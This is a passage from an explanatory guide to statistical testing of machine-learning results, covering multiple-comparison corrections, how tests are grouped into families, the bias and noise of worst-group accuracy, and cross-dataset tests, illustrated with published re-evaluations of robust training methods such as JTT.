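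The gain from this depends on the correlation. For a single row of four cells with a correlation of 0.5, the exact threshold for a 5% family-wise error rate is about 0.015, close to Bonferroni's 0.0125. In Schultzberg's simulations with a correlation of 0.95, Bonferroni's actual error rate was 1.2% instead of 5%, so there is more room for improvement.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers Bonferroni overly conservative when comparisons share test items. In one example, eight language models and five prompts make 40 combinations, and comparing every pair takes 780 tests. Schultzberg defends Bonferroni for experiments at Spotify, which have a median of two success metrics and almost no correlation between metrics. The invented table is closer to Schultzberg's case if authors test one column and to Arawjo's if they test every pair of methods.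 Romano-Wolf, an alternative to Bonferroni, was unstable below 30 samples in Arawjo's simulations, so it is a poor choice for five runs.

### What correction costs

A stricter threshold requires more runs. Schultzberg points out that Bonferroni is easy to plan for, because researchers just replace α with α/m in the formula for the number of runs. For a true gain of one standard deviation and 80% power, correcting for 12 tests raises the number of runs per method from 17 to about 30. With five runs, the power to detect this gain in a given cell falls from 29% to about 5%.

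Confidence intervals widen too. The cell examined earlier, with a lead of 1.5 points, had a 95% interval from 0.07 to 2.93 under Welch's test. Bonferroni's correction for 12 cells raises the confidence level to 99.58% and widens the interval to about −1.0 to 4.0. The probability that all 12 such intervals contain their true differences is at least 95%. Schultzberg prefers Bonferroni to Holm partly because the standard intervals that match Holm's method give no useful lower limit for the size of a significant effect.

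With rank tests, correcting for multiple tests can make it impossible to mark any cell as significant. With five runs per method, the lowest possible Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.0079, which is too high to pass Bonferroni correction in a family of seven or more tests. Holm's method would mark no cells either, because its first step uses the same threshold. Benjamini-Hochberg could still mark cells in the full table if at least eight of the 48 had this lowest p-value.

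*EnvOS* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, worked out such limits for its own family of 12 tests. If one system wins all eight pairs in which the outcomes differ, the p-value is 0.0078, above Holm's first threshold of 0.0042. Two such results could pass only if six other tests had already passed with smaller p-values, in which case both would have an adjusted p-value of 0.047. Authors can do this calculation before training anything, and it may show that a planned comparison cannot reach significance.

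### Which tests belong to one family?

The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. The claim that a method beats all four baselines on one dataset and metric needs no correction if all four tests must pass at the 5% level. If the claim is false, the method fails to beat at least one baseline, and the test against that baseline passes by luck at most 5% of the time. The chance that all four tests pass is therefore also at most 5%. The p-value for the whole claim is the largest of the four p-values. For the claim that the method beats the strongest baseline in all 12 cells, the same rule gives a p-value of 0.81.

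A claim that requires every test to pass has low power. If each test had 80% power and the tests were independent, four tests would all pass 41% of the time, and 48 would all pass about once in 45,000 attempts. Correlation between the tests improves these odds, but showing a win everywhere still takes very large gains or many runs.

Any of the 48 cells could support the claim that the method beats *some* baseline somewhere, so the correction has to cover all of them. Under Bonferroni, the smallest p-value in the example becomes 48 × 0.0008 = 0.038 and is still significant, but the second smallest becomes 0.144. This leaves one mark among the 12 cells instead of two.

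Many claims combine an "at least one" condition with an "all" condition. For example, a robustness paper might claim that its method improves worst-group accuracy on at least one of six datasets without lowering average accuracy on any. Only the six tests of worst-group accuracy then need correction, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Each test of average accuracy can use the ordinary 0.05 threshold, because the claim requires all six to show that any loss is smaller than a margin.

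Schultzberg makes the same argument for product experiments, where at least one success metric must improve and every "guardrail" metric must show no unacceptable harm. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the threshold is 0.025 instead of 0.004. But more guardrails make it harder for a good product to pass, so the experiment needs more data.

Schultzberg also applied several corrections to 1,840 comparisons from Spotify experiments. When the family included only the success metrics, the approval rate for changes was 23.1% with Bonferroni and 4.5 percentage points higher with Holm. When it also included the guardrail metrics, the difference was only 0.5 points. The choice of family can therefore matter as much as the choice of method, though these figures don't show which decisions were right because the true effects are unknown.

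Adding unrelated cells to the 12 in the example has a similar effect. The table shows how many of the original 12 cells keep their marks:

| Family | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 cells alone | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| With 12 easy wins over a weak baseline (p < 0.0001) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| With 12 cells that show no difference (p near 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Under Benjamini-Hochberg, authors can get more results against a strong baseline marked as significant by adding a weak baseline, because the small p-values from the weak baseline raise the significance threshold for every other cell. The procedure controls the false discovery rate across all 24 cells together, so the rate can be higher among the 12 that compare the method with the strong baseline.

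### Seven families in one paper

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained language models with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct, to see what abilities training could still bring out. They ran 290 exploratory tests and applied Holm's method within seven families of 10 to 150 tests each. Four results, all from one version of the model OLMo-2, show how much the families matter:

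| Comparison | p-value | Tests in family | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that changed by over 10 points: random text with or without a maths template | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.0004 |
| Runs that ended at 5% accuracy or less: same two conditions | 0.0078 | 15 | 0.10 |
| Average gain: maths questions or unrelated questions | 0.0023 | 18 | 0.042 |
| Gains against losses after training on maths questions | 0.0009 | 150 | 0.13 |

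The third comparison passes and the fourth fails, although the fourth has the smaller p-value. The fourth belongs to a family of 150 tests, many of which used two or four seeds and could not have given a p-value below 0.125. Those tests could not produce a false positive, but they still made the correction stricter.

Mao and colleagues also report a correction over all 290 tests. The first result remains significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0088, while the second has an adjusted p-value of 1. The third, which was significant within its family, would not be significant under this correction. Readers can compare the two corrections to see which conclusions depend on how Mao and colleagues grouped the tests into families.

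Other recent papers give different reasons for how they group tests into families. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines a family as the tests from which the researchers could have picked a winner, and it does not correct a single comparison fixed in advance. This rule fits the purpose of correction well, because picking the best of many results makes a false positive likely.

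*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) rejects a correction across its families of tests because their hypotheses are logically independent. Independence is a good reason to treat the hypotheses as separate claims, but it does not lower the chance of a false positive somewhere in the paper. *EnvOS* labels any result that passes within its own part of the study but not across the whole paper, which is a useful standard for borderline cases. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) names a primary and a secondary family and controls the paper-wide error rate only in the primary one.

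### Counting significant wins

Authors often summarize a table of significance marks as a count, such as "significantly better in 14 of 48 cells". This count depends on the number of runs as well as on the method. If the true gain were one standard deviation in every cell, increasing the runs per method from five to seventeen would raise the count from about 14 to about 38.

The count also includes related cells as separate successes. Fall and Gaba (2026), in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, compared two methods of choosing a formula to describe data, on 20 target formulas with five seeds each. The new method won 59 comparisons and lost 16. A test that treated all runs as independent gave p = 0.0000068. But runs on the same target tend to agree. When the runs for each target were averaged, the new method led on 15 of the 20 targets,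 and a sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gave p = 0.041. Fall and Gaba base their claim on the per-target result and note that 13 wins instead of 15 would not have been significant.

Fall and Gaba also compared the new method with three rivals on each of five types of formula. None of these 15 comparisons was significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction, so they treat the pattern of wins by type as purely descriptive. None would have been significant without correction either, since the smallest p-value was 0.375. Each type had only three to five targets, too few for a two-sided sign test to reach the 5% level.

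Correcting for multiple tests before counting wins removes some that are due to chance. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) compares search algorithms for estimating how likely an engineered system is to fail. It counts a win or loss only if the difference is significant after Holm's correction, applied in families of up to 213 tests, and calls everything else a tie. A strict correction produces many ties that may be real differences the tests missed, so the paper is right to test for equivalence separately.

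Correcting for multiple tests removes fewer significant results when many of the differences are large. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) has 16 tables of 156 tests each on how asking a chatbot for one style affects others. Of these 2,496 tests, 1,798 were significant without correction. Holm's correction left 1,400 of them significant, and Bonferroni's, which is stricter, left 1,347, or about 75%.

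### A marked and an unmarked cell may not differ

A star on one dataset and a blank on another do not establish that the method works better on the first. Gelman and Stern (2006) warned against drawing that conclusion in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. If the leads in the cells with p = 0.012 and p = 0.33 each have a known standard error of one point, they are about 2.5 and 1.0 points. They differ by 1.5 points, with a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.4, so the p-value for the difference is about 0.3.

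Under the same assumption, the leads in the 12 cells range from 0.2 to 3.4 points and average 1.9. Their variance is 0.94, and noise alone would produce a variance of about 1 if the cells were independent. Seven marks and five blanks are therefore what one would expect if the method had the same true gain of 1.9 points in every cell, and noise is enough to explain why it seems to "fail" on the unmarked datasets.

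Readers can make a similar mistake with two cells in the same row, by inferring that baseline B is better than baseline A because the new method is significantly better than A but not B. If X is the new method's score, the difference between its two leads is (X − A) − (X − B) = B − A, which doesn't depend on X. Researchers can find out whether B is better than A only by testing them against each other directly.

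### Comparisons that the table leaves out

A correction for 48 tests does not account for tests that researchers ran but did not report. Suppose a group develops ten variants of its method, none better than the baseline, trains each five times and publishes the one with the highest test score. With normally distributed scores and a shared set of baseline runs, the published variant has a 14% chance of a favourable mark in that cell, instead of 2.5%. The family should include the discarded variants, because any of them could have been published.

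Choosing when to stop training can have the same effect. In the later phase of the model's development studied by Mao and colleagues, 15 of 96 runs trained with random rewards ended with at least 50% accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems, but 35 reached that level at one or more of the scheduled evaluations. Reporting each run's best checkpoint would have more than doubled the number of successes. Another run, trained on unrelated questions, reached 86% at step 300 and ended at 22.5%. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set favours methods whose scores fluctuate more, even if it is done for every method.

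Mao and colleagues disclose that a sweep of 1,224 runs helped them choose the learning rate and another setting, and that they selected the 290 tests after seeing results. They acknowledge that Holm's method accounts only for the listed tests. For one experiment, they specified six tests before the formal runs. One was significant, with p = 0.0074 before correction and 0.044 after. These six tests are easier to interpret because their number was fixed in advance.

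A group can develop any number of variants if it chooses among them on separate validation examples and then trains the chosen one with new seeds. The luck that influenced the choice then doesn't affect the final runs. If the group chose the variant on the test set, new seeds alone are not enough, because a variant that happens to suit those examples will still have an advantage.

### Should authors correct at all?

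Some statisticians oppose routine correction. Rothman (1990) argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* that correction rests on the implausible assumption that chance explains every difference in the data. Correction also causes researchers to miss more true differences, and it weakens a result merely because the researchers tested something else, which seems odd if the two questions are unrelated.

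Clinical trial researchers have had a similar debate about multi-arm trials, in which several new treatments share one control group. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that correction should not be compulsory when the treatments are distinct. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* also bases the decision on whether the research questions are related, as they are for different doses of one drug. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, propose controlling the false discovery rate as a compromise. They note that regulators favour strict correction for trials meant to confirm that a treatment works.

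The case against correction is weaker for the invented table than for a multi-arm trial. The trial tests several new treatments, each of which could have had its own trial, whereas the table tests one new method 48 times, and a mark in any cell can be used to promote that method. If authors named one comparison in advance as the basis of their claim, Rothman's argument is persuasive, and that test needs no correction. If they choose which cells to emphasise after seeing the marks, the number of cells they could have chosen from matters.

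Schultzberg also argues that a strict method makes sense when each false positive leads to a harmful decision, and a lenient one when researchers expect many true effects and will check them later. Schultzberg cites an estimate that about 70% of the effects tested on one platform for website experiments were zero. Readers have no such estimate for the invented table, so they can't tell how many of its marks to expect by chance.

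Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose to replace the separate tests with a multilevel model, which estimates all the differences together. Classical corrections leave each estimate where it is and widen its interval. A multilevel model instead moves the estimates towards each other, and more so when the true differences vary little. In a simple version, the true leads vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and each observed lead $y_j$ has standard error σ. The estimate for cell j is then

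$$\hat\theta_j = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(y_j-\mu).$$

For the 12 cells, μ is about 1.9 and σ is 1. If τ is 0.5, each cell's estimate keeps one fifth of its distance from the average. The largest lead shrinks from 3.4 to 2.2 points, which counteracts the winner's curse, and the smallest grows from 0.2 to 1.6. If μ and τ are treated as known, the 95% interval for the smallest lead is about 0.7 to 2.5, so even that cell, with p = 0.81, appears to show a gain.

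That conclusion depends on the cells being similar. If the method fails on one dataset, the model will pull that dataset's estimate towards the average and may hide the failure. Six datasets also give little information about τ, and if τ were 2 instead of 0.5, the smallest lead would be about 0.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. A paper that uses such a model should therefore show how the estimates change with τ. It should also allow for different average gains in worst-group and average accuracy, since a method designed to raise one may lower the other.

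## Why are worst-case metrics harder to test than averages?

Half of the 48 cells in the invented table compare methods on worst-group accuracy. If $\hat a_g$ is a model's measured accuracy on group g, this metric is

$$\hat W = \min_g \hat a_g.$$

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy measured on any group of test examples. The group with the lowest score is often one that scored below its true accuracy by chance, so worst-group accuracy is biased downwards. It is also usually noisier than average accuracy, because chance errors partly cancel in an average over all test examples.

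### The lowest of several noisy scores

Suppose that a model has a true accuracy of 85% on each of four groups, and that each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. The lowest score is 85% or higher only if all four are, which happens one time in 16. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the minimum exceeds a value w is

$$P(\hat W > w) = \left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{w-a}{\sigma}\right)\right]^K,$$

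where a is the true accuracy, σ the standard error, K the number of groups and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The average of this distribution is $c_K\sigma$ below a, and $c_K$ grows with the number of groups. For four groups it is 1.03, so the expected worst-group accuracy is 85 − 1.03 × 2 = 82.9%, although no group has a true accuracy below 85%.

In the last column of the following table, the total number of test examples is fixed, so adding groups also makes each group's score noisier.

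| Groups | $c_K$ | Expected minimum, 2-point standard error per group | Expected minimum, fixed total test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 82.2% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 81.5% | 77.9% |

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, encountered this bias with a related metric. Their models output a set of possible labels, which should include the right label 90% of the time in each of four groups. They had decided in advance that every method's coverage in its lowest group should be within two points of this target, which happened in only one of eight settings. But when they simulated a procedure that works exactly as intended, coverage in its lowest group averaged 87.0% on Waterbirds, so a perfect procedure would usually have failed too. The average over the groups was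 on target, at 90.2%.

The bias depends on how similar a method's accuracies are across groups, so it does not always cancel when methods are compared. A group that is far behind the others is almost always the measured minimum, so there is little bias. Suppose a baseline's true accuracy is 85% on one group and 95% on the other three, while the new method's is 86% on all four. The new method's true worst-group accuracy is one point higher, but its measured value averages 83.9%, 1.1 points below the baseline's. The metric therefore disadvantages methods that equalise accuracy across groups.

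The minimum also varies more than an average. With four equally large and equally accurate groups, the minimum has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the average over the groups. If one group is far behind, the minimum has that group's standard error of 2 points. Detecting the same difference therefore takes two to four times as much data as it would with the average.

More runs do not remove the bias, because all runs share the error from the choice of test examples. The error from the seeds also remains if authors calculate each run's worst-group accuracy and then average, because the seed can lower a different group's accuracy in each run. If the whole 2-point error came from seeds, this average would stay near 82.9% however many runs they added. Averaging each group's accuracy over five runs before taking the minimum would give about 84.1%. The first figure describes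 the worst group of a typical single model, and the second is closer to the method's average accuracy on its hardest group. Both can be useful, so a paper should state which one it reports.

### The smallest group sets the noise

CelebA's smallest group, blond men, has only 1,749 portraits, according to the dataset comparison in *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025). Most of them are in the training set. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the sizes of the training, validation and test sets. The test counts below are estimates that assume the validation and test sets contain the group in proportion to their sizes.

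| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group | blond men | waterbirds on land |
| In the whole dataset | 1,749 | 831 |
| In the training set | 1,387 | 56 |
| In the test set (estimate) | 180 | 640 |
| All test images | 19,962 | 5,794 |
| Standard error at 85% accuracy, smallest group | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error at 85% accuracy, all test images | 0.25 points | 0.47 points |

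On CelebA, classifying one more photograph of a blond man correctly raises worst-group accuracy by more than half a point, so a two-point lead amounts to about four photographs. Some benchmarks have even smaller groups. NICO++ has 60 classes in 6 settings, or 360 possible groups. Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on NICO++ of exactly 33.3% for two methods and exactly 25.0% for another, with no variation across three runs. This suggests that the lowest-scoring group contains only a handful of test images.

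### When the best of 36 prompts is no better than chance

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied worst-group gains from choosing prompts, the written instructions a language model receives with each example. An optimizer program has a language model write new prompts, tests them and keeps the best, without any training. Papers on such programs often report how much the best prompt raises worst-group accuracy over the original.

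Marchenko and Somov collected prompts from several optimizers and added eleven edits of the original prompt that changed only how strict the model should be in unclear cases. Gemma 3 12B then classified comments as toxic or not (CivilComments and a multilingual dataset) and judged whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI). The metric was the lowest balanced accuracy of any group, with balanced accuracy being the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

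To estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce, they resampled the test examples 4,000 times. In each resample, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain, which simulates a case where no prompt is truly better than the original, and recorded the largest difference. The estimate is the average of these largest differences.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
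|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 identities mentioned | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| Prompts compared with the original | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain, in points | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Gain expected by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| p-value for the best gain | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| Gain expected by chance without groups | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Resamples in which a prompt's worst group stays the worst (median) | 47% | 91% | 93% |

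On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than luck alone would produce on average. The prompts changed the model's answers mainly by making it more or less likely to call a comment toxic, and none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test set. The gain expected by chance is high on this dataset partly because the worst group varies between prompts. This makes the prompts' errors less correlated, so the luckiest of the 36 stands out more.

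On the multilingual data, the minimum hid a gain. With the original prompt, the model did worst on Amharic, at 72.1%. A prompt from the optimizer GEPA raised this to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the new minimum, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not significant. In general, if $g_0$ is the group that was worst at the start,

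$$\hat W_{\text{new}} - \hat W_{\text{old}} \le \hat a_{g_0,\text{new}} - \hat a_{g_0,\text{old}},$$

and the two sides are equal only if $g_0$ is still the worst.

A change in strictness doesn't explain the Amharic gain. At almost the same rate of false alarms, the GEPA prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, while the best strictness edit caught 76%. Still, the smaller figure, 2.4 points, is the relevant estimate for a user who cares about the lowest score in any language.

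The number of groups also mattered. On the whole MultiNLI test set, 17 of the 22 optimizer prompts were significantly better than the original. Marchenko and Somov then divided the same examples at random into ten groups and compared the prompts on their lowest-scoring group. Over many such divisions, the median number of significant gains was zero, although the predictions were the same. Because the groups were random, the metric alone caused this loss. With the ten real genres, two gains remained significant. The same genre scored lowest under every prompt, which made the minimum more stable, and the best gain was larger in that genre than on the whole test set (3.8 points against 2.3).

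Four prompts significantly improved results on the group that was initially worst. When Marchenko and Somov tried them on two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, no gain held in any of the eight comparisons, and three showed significant losses. Of the 18 predictions they wrote down before their follow-up studies, five held, four held in part and nine failed. For example, they expected the worst MultiNLI genre to change for at least 8 of the 22 optimizer prompts, but it changed for none. The stability of the worst group is evidently hard to predict, so researchers need to measure it.

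### What carries over to training algorithms

The bias, the moving minimum and the problems caused by extra groups follow from the definition of the metric, so they affect training algorithms too. The comparison with the luckiest of 36 applies only if researchers try many variants on the test set and report the best. The figure of 2.7 points does not apply to training algorithms. It came from resampling only the test examples, because the prompted model's setting made it nearly deterministic. Training adds differences between seeds, which would increase the gain expected by chance.

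The worst group is easier to identify on some benchmarks than on others. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of ordinarily trained models on every group. On CelebA, the model classified 47.2% of blond men correctly and at least 89.1% of every other group, so blond men were clearly the worst group. On Waterbirds, it classified 72.6% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of landbirds on water correctly, and a slightly different test set could have reversed their order. A method that raised accuracy by ten points only for waterbirds on land would improve worst-group accuracy by 0.7 points, because landbirds on water would become the worst group.

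Groups in this field usually combine a class with another feature, such as blond hair with gender. The lowest score can therefore also mislead readers, because a method can raise it by moving errors from one class to the other. Marchenko and Somov also scored their prompts on 16 such groups. One prompt raised accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention black people by 22 points but lowered accuracy on toxic ones from 82.4% to 60.8%. Balanced accuracy across the two groups hardly changed, from 67.7% to 67.9%.

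### Choosing hyperparameters by the worst group

JTT, the training method of Liu and colleagues, doesn't need group labels for the training examples. It trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the examples the model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those examples appear many times. But it needs group labels in the validation set, because the researchers use them to choose hyperparameters. The following table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set for JTT and two earlier methods, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure, which also emphasise difficult examples. "Average" and "worst group" refer to the validation accuracy by which the researchers chose the hyperparameters.

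| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Choosing hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy rather than average accuracy changed the scores by 14 to 53 points, whereas the three methods differed by at most 18 points under the same rule. On Waterbirds, ordinary training tuned by worst-group accuracy reached 72.6%, ten points more than JTT tuned by average accuracy. A table that used different rules for different methods could therefore reverse their order.

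Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy also adds the noise in that minimum to the search. The CelebA validation set, like the test set, has only about 180 blond men. If researchers tried 50 equally good settings with independent errors, the highest-scoring one would look about six points better than it was. The real figure is lower because all the settings are evaluated on the same photographs. This error doesn't inflate the test score, but it makes the choice of setting partly random.

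Liu and colleagues also tested JTT with smaller validation sets. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation images, it still reached 86.9% on the test set. With a twentieth, or about 60 images, it reached 76.0%. Only six or seven of those images would be from the smallest group. On CelebA, JTT reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the images.

When a dataset has many groups, the lowest group accuracy on the validation set can be a poor guide to the lowest group accuracy on the test set. Mussard and colleagues created datasets with K image classes, each shown in K visual styles, for a total of K² groups. On a texture dataset with at least 16 groups, they got higher worst-group test accuracy when they selected models by the average of the three lowest validation group accuracies than by the lowest one alone. With 64 groups, even ordinary average accuracy was a slightly better guide than the lowest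 group accuracy.

Researchers without group labels can select models by accuracy on the worst class. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower with this method than with the best possible choice, and 15.0 points lower when models were selected by overall accuracy.

### Re-evaluations of robust training methods

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, which appeared the same year as JTT, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared JTT with ordinary training, group DRO and four simple ways of balancing the data. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, ran each five times and selected by worst-group validation accuracy. The table compares their worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations, to those in the original JTT paper.

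| Dataset | Ordinary training, Liu and colleagues | JTT, Liu and colleagues | Ordinary training, Idrissi and colleagues | JTT, Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 85.6 ± 0.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 75.6 ± 7.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 67.6 ± 1.2% | 67.5 ± 1.9% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 61.3 ± 2.0% | 67.8 ± 1.6% |

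JTT's average lead over ordinary training shrank from 16 points to 0.6, mostly because ordinary training did 12 points better than before. Both studies selected by worst-group accuracy, so the selection rule does not explain the change. A more thorough hyperparameter search for the baseline is a more likely reason. Group DRO averaged 80.5%, and discarding examples until all groups were the same size gave 78.8%.

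Idrissi and colleagues tested several averages together and concluded that the methods without group labels performed similarly, apart from one balancing method that did worse on CivilComments. But JTT scored 6.5 points higher than ordinary training on that dataset in their results, and a Welch test on the reported averages and standard deviations gives p < 0.001. On CelebA, JTT scored 4.1 points lower, but its scores varied so much that detecting a true gap of this size would take about 35 runs per method. The re-evaluation refutes JTT's large average lead over ordinary training but does not show that the two methods perform equally well.

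Two years later, Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. They tried 16 combinations of hyperparameters per method and dataset and repeated the best one with three seeds. Without group labels in the training or validation set, ordinary training averaged 59.9% accuracy on the worst group and JTT 60.1%. The best method, DFR, which retrains only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network on balanced data, averaged 66.2%. The methods helped mainly on datasets with misleading correlations or rare classes, and not when the test set contained kinds of examples missing from the training set.

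In 2025, Mussard and colleagues repeated the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues with up to 144 groups. Simple balancing was still competitive. With 144 groups, no method that trains without group labels was significantly better than ordinary training on any of eight datasets. Mussard and colleagues suggest that more varied examples make models rely less on misleading features. Another possible explanation is that worst-group accuracy, the minimum over 144 groups, is too noisy to reveal real differences. On several datasets it came close to zero while average accuracy remained fairly high. Scoring the same models on fewer, larger groups would help distinguish the two explanations.

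### Better on the worst group and no worse on average

Papers on robust training often claim that a method improves the worst group without losing average accuracy. Both scores come from the same runs and test examples, so two favourable marks do not confirm the claim independently. A run that fails usually scores low on both metrics, so a favourable mark that arises by chance on one makes a chance mark on the other more likely, as with two baselines in the same row. The scores can also be negatively correlated, for instance when runs that rely less on the background do better on rare combinations of object and background but worse on common ones.

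The claim that a method improves worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy by δ or more also needs two different tests. Here $\Delta_W$ and $\Delta_A$ are the true differences in worst-group and average accuracy between the method and its baseline. A superiority test has to reject $\Delta_W \le 0$, and a non-inferiority test, which is one half of an equivalence test with margin δ, has to reject $\Delta_A \le -\delta$. Because the claim requires both rejections, neither test needs a correction for multiple testing.

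Suppose the new method leads by 6 points on the worst group, with five runs per method and a standard deviation of 3 points for each. Welch's test gives p = 0.013, so the new method passes the superiority test. On average accuracy, it is 0.3 points behind, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for each method. The usual test finds no significant difference (p = 0.37) and would leave this cell blank. The lower end of the 90% interval is −0.9 points, so the new method passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point but fails with a margin of 0.5. If the true averages were equal, the test with the 0.5-point margin would need about 14 runs per method for 80% power.

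Liu and colleagues describe JTT's loss of average accuracy as modest. It averaged 4.2 points over the four datasets, ranging from 1.5 on CivilComments to 7.6 on CelebA, so JTT would fail a test with a one-point margin on all of them. On the CelebA test set, JTT makes about 1,500 more errors overall but correctly classifies at least 60 more blond men, the worst group. That may be a good trade if errors on this group are especially harmful, but the authors have to argue for it.

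As in any equivalence test, researchers also need to fix the margin in advance. Octadion and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this for their equivalence checks.

### Alternatives to the minimum

| Statistic | Advantage over the minimum | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the lowest few groups | less noise | a severe failure in one group can disappear in the average |
| One group fixed in advance | cannot move to another group | misses a new worst group |
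| Average over all groups, equally weighted | least noise | gains on easy groups can hide losses on hard ones |
| Every group separately | shows which groups changed | needs correction for multiple tests |

Marchenko and Somov checked how well worst-case metrics replicate by repeatedly splitting each test set in half. On CivilComments, 60% of the differences detected in one half using the minimum group score held in the other, compared with 69% for the average of the lowest quarter of groups and 89% for the average over all groups. On MultiNLI, the figures were 82%, 93% and 97%. There, 11 of 22 optimizer prompts were significantly better than the original when measured by the average of the lowest quarter, compared with 2 when measured by the minimum.

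They also tried a smoothed minimum, which gives every group some weight and low-scoring groups more. It replicated almost as well as the average over all groups, but mainly because it no longer measured the worst group. On CivilComments, it ranked the prompts almost identically to that average.

A group chosen in advance is the simplest to test, because its accuracy behaves like any other average. Researchers can choose it using earlier papers or the baseline's validation scores. If they choose the baseline's lowest group on the test set itself, part of that low score is due to chance, and the new method will seem to improve on it. Marchenko and Somov estimate that this effect accounts for less than a twentieth of the gains on Amharic, which they had named as the likely worst language before collecting the data. On CelebA, blond men are the obvious choice. On Waterbirds, the two lowest groups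 are so close that researchers should choose both in advance.

A test on one fixed group doesn't measure changes in the other groups. A paper that reported only Amharic would have left out the 3.2-point drop in German, so authors who test one fixed group should also report the accuracy of every group. Those accuracies can still miss some failures. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-class precision is the lowest such share among the classes. In a medical test, lower precision could mean more false alarms.

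## How can the claim be tested across datasets?

Every test described so far compares methods on one dataset at a time, even after correction for the number of tests. Testing whether a method is better in general on datasets of a certain kind requires treating the datasets as the sample. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) set out what became the standard approach. Each dataset contributes one number, the difference between two methods' average scores, so the sample size is the number of datasets. Repeated runs make each difference more precise but do not increase the sample size.

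The approach avoids some problems of tests on a single dataset. It estimates noise from the spread of the gains between datasets, rather than between runs or cross-validation folds, so overlapping training sets do no harm. Luck with seeds, test examples or a hyperparameter search adds to that spread if it affects each dataset separately. Unequal tuning is still a problem, because it favours the same method on every dataset.

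### Six gains and three marks

Suppose the new method has the following gains over one baseline in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points. Each gain is an average over five runs per method, and both methods have a standard deviation of one point between runs.

| Dataset | Gain | Rank by absolute size | p-value within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.0 | 6 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | +2.5 | 5 | 0.004 |
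| 3 | +1.8 | 4 | 0.022 |
| 4 | +0.9 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 5 | +0.4 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 2 | 0.37 |

A table of significance marks would show three stars for the new method and none for the baseline. The group can test the gains across datasets with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, using datasets in place of seeds. The ranks of the positive gains add up to 19, and the rank of the negative gain is 2. In six of the 64 possible patterns of signs, either the positive or the negative ranks add up to 2 or less, so p = 6/64 = 0.094. A paired t-test on the six gains gives p = 0.07. The average gain is 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.2.

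The three stars and the non-significant overall result are compatible. The stars are evidence that the new method is better on datasets 1 to 3. The overall result is not significant because the gains vary too much across the six datasets to give a precise estimate of the average gain on further datasets.

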